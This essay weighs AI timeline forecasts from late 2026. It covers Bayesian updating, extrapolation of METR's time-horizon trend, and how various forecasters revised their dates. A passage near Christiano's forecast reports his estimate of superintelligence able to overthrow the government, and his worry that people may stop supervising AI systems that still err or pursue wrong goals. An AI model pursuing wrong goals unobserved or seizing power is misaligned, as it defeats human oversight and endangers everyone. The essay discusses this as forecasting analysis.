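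Cunningham and colleagues also expect "growth spurts", because AI will help with some parts of model training more than others. If training needs two processes that use equal amounts of compute, and AI can improve only one of them, the total compute needed can fall by at most half. Some methods also have a ceiling. For example, a program that already uses half of a chip's capacity can at best become twice as fast. A year of doubled progress might be such a spurt. METR saw no evidence of a significant bottleneck in the next 12 months, but it is not confident in this conclusion, and its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times during the assessment.

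An acceleration may also be limited to some abilities. The loop needs only those that help improve algorithms, and many of them produce results that software can check quickly. Models could become very good at this kind of research while improving more slowly at work that is harder to check. That would shorten the timeline for automating AI research more than the timeline for AGI. The AGI timeline would shorten as well if progress in these skills also improved the others, which Cunningham and colleagues consider possible.

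## How the evidence should change a forecast

In November 2026 several forecasters moved their dates for highly capable AI years earlier, although agents still needed human oversight. Whether they were right to do so depends on how much each piece of evidence should count.

The standard rule compares two hypotheses. AGI is "near" if it arrives by some chosen date and "far" if it doesn't. The forecaster asks how probable an observation was under each hypothesis and divides the first probability by the second. The result is the likelihood ratio, and she multiplies her odds by it:

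new odds = old odds × P(observation if AGI is near) / P(observation if AGI is far)

As an illustration, suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 30 percent chance of arriving by the end of 2030, which is odds of 30 to 70, or 0.43. She thinks the chance of agents still needing human oversight today was 90 percent if AGI arrives by then and 99 percent if it doesn't. Seeing that they do need it gives a likelihood ratio of 90/99, or 0.91, which lowers her odds to 0.39 and her probability to about 28 percent.

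Suppose instead that the time horizon stops growing for a year. She gives this a 30 percent chance if AGI is near and a 60 percent chance if it is far. The likelihood ratio is 0.5, so her probability of near AGI falls to about 18 percent.

| Observation | Chance if AGI is near | Chance if AGI is far | 30% becomes | 30% becomes, if she sees the opposite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents need oversight today | 90% | 99% | 28% | 81% |
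| The time horizon stops growing for a year | 30% | 60% | 18% | 43% |

The need for oversight hardly changes a forecast, because it is expected under both short and long timelines. A system that will work without help in 2030 may well need a lot of help in 2026. A stall in the growth trend would change the forecast more, because most short timelines depend on a few more years of fast growth.

The last column is calculated from the same numbers. Agents doing a researcher's job for months without help would be ten times as probable if AGI is near as if it is far, so seeing this should raise her forecast to 81 percent. If a stall would lower her forecast to 18 percent, a year of continued growth must raise it to 43 percent. METR's time horizons kept growing through 2026, so a sceptic who would have treated a stall as important evidence should have shortened their timeline somewhat.

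She should also avoid counting the same fact repeatedly. Komoroske's notes and Patel's account of trouble with transcripts both describe models that fell short without human help. If she treated ten such reports as independent, each with a likelihood ratio of 0.91, her forecast would fall from 30 percent to 14 percent. But once she knows that agents need oversight, another example adds very little evidence unless it shows something new, such as a kind of mistake that isn't becoming rarer.

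Komoroske's objection has more force against forecasts of AGI by the end of 2027 than against forecasts for the early 2030s, because frequent interventions in November 2026 would be more surprising if AGI were about a year away. For example, she might expect frequent interventions with 60 percent probability if AGI will arrive by the end of 2027, and 99 percent if it won't. Seeing them would then lower a 30 percent forecast to 21 percent.

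### When a sceptic can reject these numbers

A sceptic might reject the 90 percent because he expects the need for oversight to fade gradually over many years, so if AGI were four years away, people would already be stepping in much less often. This is reasonable, but it depends on how fast interventions are declining. The share of two-to-four-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents finished alone doubled between March and October, which looks like some decline in the need for oversight.

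A deeper objection is that growth on familiar tasks doesn't show progress towards general intelligence. In *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, Tsvi reconstructs the argument for short timelines as an induction that because AI systems keep succeeding at new tasks, they will soon succeed at truly novel ones. He asks what justifies that step. He thinks a strong mind needs many algorithmic ideas, and argues that evolution found them through a very long and varied search, while people have only a few. If he is right, the time horizon could grow just as fast even if AGI were decades away, so the likelihood ratio for continued growth is close to one.

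Someone who thinks growth in the horizon isn't evidence about AGI should treat a stall the same way. This also applies to LeCun's claim that autoregressive models are doomed, because a better score from a doomed architecture shouldn't shorten a timeline. Tsvi and LeCun would still need to name something that would surprise them. For Tsvi, it would be success on tasks that require a system to come up with its own new ideas.

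Abram, who took the other side in the discussion, put the chance of fast, self-improving general intelligence by 2029 at around 50 percent. He agreed that models did badly on novel work. When he asked one to prove a new theorem, the proof usually contained a basic logical error, and newer models' errors were only harder to spot. But he didn't think the weakness was fundamental. Developers had already changed their methods twice, first with chat training and then with reasoning models, and they could try again when an attempt to improve a model failed. AI systems also wouldn't have to match people at everything, as long as they kept improving at the skills that speed up AI research.

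Mathematics has since provided some evidence on this disagreement. BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) reports that AI fuelled a surge of mathematical advances in October 2026, which Paul Christiano thinks surpassed those of the previous decade. Christiano, who helped introduce the human-feedback training behind modern chatbots, thinks machine learning could see similar gains, although it is messier and needs more computing power. The surge weakens the claim that models can't do novel work. It is weaker evidence that they can do such work where nobody can check the result, because proofs are among the easiest discoveries to check.

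### Extending the trend

A forecaster who accepts that the trend is informative can extend it. If the doubling time stays constant,

time needed = doubling time × log2(required horizon / current horizon).

Claude Mythos Preview had a 50 percent time horizon of at least 16 hours in early 2026. A work-month is about 167 hours, which is 3.4 doublings from 16 hours. At METR's latest figure of 3.6 months per doubling, models would reach a work-month horizon about a year later.

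The calculation gives a very different result if it starts from real work. Naam's figure for OpenAI's own tasks is 16 minutes. A work-month is 626 times as long, so reaching it takes 9.3 doublings. That is about 33 months at 3.6 months per doubling, or 65 months at the older pace of seven months per doubling.

The 16-hour horizon is measured at 50 percent success and the 16-minute horizon at 80 percent, which explains part of the difference between them. The table lists the two success rates separately and adds a work-year of 2,000 hours as a harder target. Each cell gives two times, the first assuming that the horizon doubles every 3.6 months and the second that it doubles every seven.

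| Starting horizon | Months to a work-month | Months to a work-year |
|---|---|---|
| 40 hours (METR's newest tasks, 50%) | 7 or 14 | 20 or 40 |
| 16 hours (Mythos Preview, 50%) | 12 or 24 | 25 or 49 |
| 4 hours (Mythos Preview, 80%) | 19 or 38 | 32 or 63 |
| 16 minutes (Naam's figure for OpenAI, 80%) | 33 or 65 | 46 or 90 |

A lower time horizon today delays a forecast by a fixed amount, but slower growth adds delay at every doubling. At METR's latest rate of one doubling every 3.6 months, Naam's 33-fold gap in level adds about 18 months. Going from 16 minutes to a work-month would take 32 months longer if each doubling took seven months instead of 3.6. At 19 months per doubling, which is one reading of OpenAI's 80 percent results, it would take almost 15 years in total. Slowing from 3.6 to seven months per doubling therefore adds more delay than Naam's gap for targets more than about five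 doublings away, and less for nearer ones.

The doubling time may also change. Suppose the first doubling from 16 minutes takes 3.6 months and each later one takes 10 percent less time than the last. Models would then reach a work-month in about 22 months instead of 33, and any horizon, however long, within three years. If each doubling instead takes 10 percent longer than the last, reaching a work-month takes 51 months. These cases are hard to distinguish with a year of data, which covers only three or four doublings.

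People who expect the trend to speed up usually point to AI's contribution to AI research. The trend could also slow down. Tsvi points out that models learn mostly from data made by people, so progress could stall somewhere within the range of human ability. Abram accepts this for models that only imitate text, but he thinks training on automatically graded problems raises the limit. Christiano told an audience in Toronto that progress can't continue at the current pace forever, but that there was "really no evidence" of a slowdown within the next four years.

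### Which horizon would be enough

Nobody knows what horizon an AGI would need. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's blog proposed an upper limit based on a working life. A software engineer might spend a quarter of a 40-year career writing software, so no task that one person completes takes more than about ten years of continuous work. The commenter would call an AI with an 80 percent horizon of that length superhuman. Ten work-years is about 12 doublings from Mythos Preview's four hours, which would take a little under four years at the latest pace.

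The required horizon could be much shorter. Many year-long projects consist of pieces that each take a few weeks, connected by notes and plans. If agents could do 80-hour pieces reliably and keep good records, they might be able to continue such a project indefinitely. But some work doesn't divide this way. A scientist may spend a year on one hard problem and mostly learn why particular approaches fail. It is unclear how much economically important work is like this, and the answer could change the required horizon by a factor of ten or more. At 3.6 months per doubling, a factor of ten would shift the forecast by about a year.

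A forecast should also account for Marcus's complaint about the 50 percent bar. On Ord's constant-hazard model, the 99 percent horizon lags the 50 percent horizon by about six doublings, or 22 months at the latest pace. If METR's 40-hour figure is right, models would reach 50 percent success on work-month tasks around the middle of 2027 and 99 percent in the spring of 2029. Measured curves are flatter than those in Ord's model, so the real delay would probably be longer. Requiring high reliability therefore moves the forecast date of AGI later, but it would not turn a short timeline into one of several decades without other assumptions.

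Probably no horizon would be sufficient on its own. A long horizon is good evidence that accumulated errors no longer prevent long work, but a model could finish year-long projects that software can score and still choose poor research questions or fail to learn on the job.

The AI Futures Project once based its forecasts heavily on METR's trend but has moved partly away from it. Its original model used coding time horizons to predict when an "automated coder" would arrive, meaning an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) added evidence on revenue and on uplift, which is how much AI speeds people up. A commenter on the earlier *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) had argued that a solid uplift trend would be significantly better than METR's. Using uplift avoids the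 problem of choosing a required time horizon, but the uplift evidence so far rests largely on workers' estimates of their own productivity.

### What forecasters expected in November 2026

The AI Futures Project made the largest revision on 10 November. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now all expected a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) to arrive in 2027, assuming that nobody substantially and deliberately slows development. SAR is roughly the point at which a company would rather have only AI researchers than the world's best human researchers without AI. They also gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that TED-AI, which could automate all white-collar work, would arrive before 2028.

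In August, Daniel Kokotajlo, who had the shortest timelines in the group, had put the chance of SAR before 2029 at 50 percent. In a post that Zvi reproduces, Eli Lifland says his median had been around 2030. The main reason for the change was METR's assessment of Anthropic, from which the group calculated that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast.

Lifland and colleagues used several methods, and none of those they list extends METR's time horizon:

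- Extending the recent growth in models' research taste in a straight line gives SAR in July or September 2027.
- Extending the share of Anthropic's research that AI carries out gives late 2027.
- Extending employees' estimates of how much AI helps them gives mid-2028.
- Keeping only the runs of the group's own model that match METR's estimate gives a median of February 2027.

The agreement between these results is weaker evidence than it seems. The first and last both rely on METR's finding that progress has accelerated, and if METR's estimate is too high, both dates are too early. The last also relies on a model in which such a speed-up by November had less than a 4 percent chance. Discarding the runs that don't match leaves those in which automation feeds back on itself most strongly, and these may have matched for the wrong reason. The group looked for an explanation of the model's error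 but reached no strong conclusions.

Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board, gives a one in three chance of superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year if nobody slows down (Patel 2026, *Paul Christiano*). By superintelligence he means AI much better than people at almost everything. Quotations in Zvi (2026), *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, show that two recent developments had changed his view: AI's performance on research tasks in mathematics and computer science, and METR's findings at Anthropic.

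According to BetaKit, Christiano expects large parts of AI development to become extremely hard for people to follow, so developers will have to use AI systems to measure and review other AI systems. People might then stop supervising because they can't keep up, while the systems still make mistakes or pursue the wrong goals. In that case, a fall in human interventions would not show that the systems had become reliable.

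Several people who took METR's report seriously changed their forecasts less. Zvi thinks SAR in 2027 is slightly less than 50 percent likely, and would be surprised but not shocked if nothing close to it existed by the end of 2028. Tadepalli at first largely endorsed the report's findings but later decided that people were updating too quickly (*I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, 2026).

In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, an episode Patel (2026) published on 27 November, Ege Erdil and Kokotajlo debated whether an intelligence explosion would produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Erdil put the probability at about 20 percent and Kokotajlo at more than 50. Those are odds of about 0.25 and more than 1, so evidence four times as probable if the event will happen as if it won't would bring Erdil to even odds. Their disagreement is small compared with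 the difference between either of them and someone who gives the event one chance in a thousand.

Patel is perhaps the clearest example of someone who accepts much of Komoroske's observation but rejects his conclusion. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), he says that models are less productive because they lack basic learning abilities, as he had argued for a year and a half. He still expects superintelligence by 2030 because he thinks AI will improve itself.

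Earlier in 2026, the blogger Scott Alexander gave a much wider range in Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*. He defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90 percent of knowledge-work jobs, and he bases his dates partly on METR's trend. His reasons AGI might take longer include a lack of continuous learning and a shortage of computing power around 2028. He also gives even odds that less than ten years will pass between AI being able to do these jobs and AI actually doing half of knowledge work. Many office workers could therefore still be checking AI's work for years after AI meets his definition of AGI.

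| Forecaster | What has to exist | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | SAR | Likely in 2027, without a deliberate slowdown |
| Lifland and colleagues | TED-AI | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Christiano, in Patel | Superintelligence able to overthrow the government | About 33% within a year, without a slowdown |
| Zvi | SAR | Under 50% in 2027 |
| Kokotajlo, in Patel | AI more competent than any human expert | Over 50% before 2029 |
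| Erdil, in Patel | The same | About 20% before 2029 |
| Erdil, in Patel | Full automation | Median 2040 |
| Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten | AI able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs | 25% by 2027, 50% by 2034, 75% by 2045 |

Most of these people write about AI regularly, and many worry about its risks, so they are a poor sample of expert opinion. The 2023 survey of AI researchers gave a median of 2047 for high-level machine intelligence, but it predates the evidence from 2026.

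The phrase "without a slowdown" also excludes a possibility that lowers the overall chance. OpenAI had already shelved a model for safety reasons by then. If SAR has a 60 percent chance of arriving in 2027 without a slowdown, and there is a 25 percent chance of a slowdown long enough to prevent it, the overall chance is 45 percent.

Naam gives no date for AGI in his comparison of benchmarks with real work. He disagrees with the short forecasts mainly about which observation should go into the formula. Marcus and LeCun also object to the reasoning behind short timelines more than they offer dates of their own.

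### How much one report should count

METR's assessment of Anthropic moved forecasts by years, so it matters how likely the same findings would have been if AGI were far away. Suppose a forecaster gives SAR in 2027 a 20 percent chance. She thinks there was a 60 percent chance that METR would report a doubling if SAR is coming in 2027, and a 20 percent chance if it isn't. The likelihood ratio is 3, so she should raise her forecast to 43 percent. If other causes would often have produced similar findings, and the chance of a reported doubling without SAR in 2027 was really 40 percent, the ratio is only 1.5 and she should raise her forecast to just 27 percent.

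Tadepalli proposes one such cause: faster growth in the compute Anthropic uses for experiments. When AI makes researchers more productive, a company has good reason to give them more compute to test their ideas. In a model by Greenblatt, doubling the growth rate of experimental compute makes overall progress 1.24 times as fast, even if AI helps no more than before. If the effects multiply, dividing METR's 1.9 by 1.24 leaves about 1.5. Naam cites a related analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration.

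Tadepalli also doubts employees' estimates of how much AI helps them. He had earlier shown that AI making each researcher work seven times as fast could alone explain a speed-up of about 1.6. But in the same model, a sevenfold gain implies that Anthropic would rather dismiss 98 percent of its researchers, or lose 91 percent of its experimental compute, than give up its best models. He suspects that few researchers there would agree. OpenAI asked its staff a similar question, and the median researcher would give up 30 percent of the team's compute or 40 percent of its headcount to keep using frontier AI instead of GPT-5.2. He calculates that this implies researchers work about 1.3 times as fast and overall progress is only 1.10 to 1.12 times as fast.

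This comparison probably understates AI's contribution. OpenAI's question compares the newest models with GPT-5.2, which was already useful, while the sevenfold figure compares them with working without AI. The two companies may also differ. Tadepalli expects the true effect to be slightly higher than the survey implies.

Google's recent progress is further evidence against a decisive advantage from AI-assisted research. Tadepalli writes that Google's newest Gemini models have caught up on public benchmarks, although its results on research automation look more like OpenAI's than like what METR describes at Anthropic. He concedes that Google may still be behind on unreleased models.

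His strongest objection concerns TED-AI. METR studied the automation of AI research, and many people with long timelines accept that this could happen soon. They doubt that a superhuman AI researcher would quickly learn everything else, because other fields may require data that someone has to collect in the world. The forecast is the product of two probabilities:

P(TED-AI before 2028) = P(SAR early enough) × P(TED-AI follows before 2028, given that SAR).

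METR's report affects only the first probability. Suppose two people fully accept the report and raise that probability from 20 percent to 60. The one who puts the second probability at 60 percent should raise their overall forecast from 12 percent to 36, while the one who puts it at 10 percent should go only from 2 percent to 6. Komoroske's claim that models need contact with the real world is much more relevant to the second probability than to the first, since AI researchers can test many of their ideas on a computer.

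Zvi argues that the report shouldn't have moved people much because it confirmed what the companies had already said. If a forecaster expected METR to find a doubling, her timeline should already have been shorter before the report came out. Her likelihood ratio for the report would be close to one, but only because she had already counted most of the evidence.

### Track records

The scenario *AI 2027* is the best-known short timeline, and how accurate it has been depends on what one measures. The year in its title was never a firm prediction. In the podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (AXRP, 2026), Lifland says the scenario's dates were close to Kokotajlo's median forecast when the team began writing. By publication that median had moved somewhat later, but the team still saw 2027 as one of the most likely years.

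*Checking in on AI-2027* (2025) found that reality was only about a month behind the scenario at the end of September 2025. It checked predictions for the first few months, which its author calls the easiest to verify. The scenario's own authors later put progress at 65 percent of the predicted pace, in a grading quoted in a discussion on the blog Second Thoughts. That average mostly reflected benchmark scores and data centre construction. Revenue at the leading companies was at 80 percent of the prediction, but uplift was at only 17 percent. A reply in the same discussion says revenue has since overtaken the prediction.

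By November 2026, Lifland and colleagues judged that AI's contribution to the pace of progress was five months ahead of the scenario. Naam looked at task length and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. In the scenario, models should by now complete software tasks that take people months, but METR's newest result is about a week, and the tasks that agents finish reliably at OpenAI are far shorter. Both conclusions could be right if AI can speed up research without doing very long tasks alone. The scenario would then be right about when research speeds up, but this would not confirm its prediction that agents no longer need people.

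The same group has revised its timelines in both directions. In December 2025, *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) introduced a new model that put full coding automation three to five years later than the old one had, largely because it projected that AI would speed up research less before that point. In April 2026, Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). In August the group's timelines became only slightly shorter, and it felt "somewhat more confident" in them. Less than three months later it moved SAR to 2027 because of an early speed-up of the kind it had discounted in December 2025.

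The group followed the rule by changing its forecast when the evidence changed, and it published its error. But its dates moved by years twice within 12 months, so they are less certain than any one median makes them look. Readers of the November update should probably expect the next surprise to move the dates by years again, in either direction.

Other well-informed forecasters have mostly erred by expecting too little progress. Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* notes that METR's own team had not expected substantial acceleration, and that Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. Christiano says the most obvious error in his past predictions is that things have moved much faster than he anticipated. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* reports that Opus 4.5 and Codex 5.2 were significantly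 above the author's expectations, and that Opus 4.6 then exceeded them again. Repeated surprises in the same direction suggest that a forecaster is adjusting too little each time.

Anthropic predicted "powerful AI" by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* judged the prediction unlikely to come true. It gave the company some credit for making a prediction, but wished it were more precise and came with intermediate predictions. Only months before the deadline, Anthropic's own index showed no area of its research in which AI was fully autonomous.

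Sceptics are harder to grade because many, like Komoroske, name an obstacle without saying when it should stop mattering. A sceptic who says only that AGI is not imminent can't be proved wrong until it arrives, and gets no credit for the years in which he was right. Erdil is an exception, because he predicts that in 2027, the year Kokotajlo expects superintelligence, AI will be able to beat any video game on the online store Steam and control robots to do simple physical jobs, such as folding laundry, at roughly human speed.
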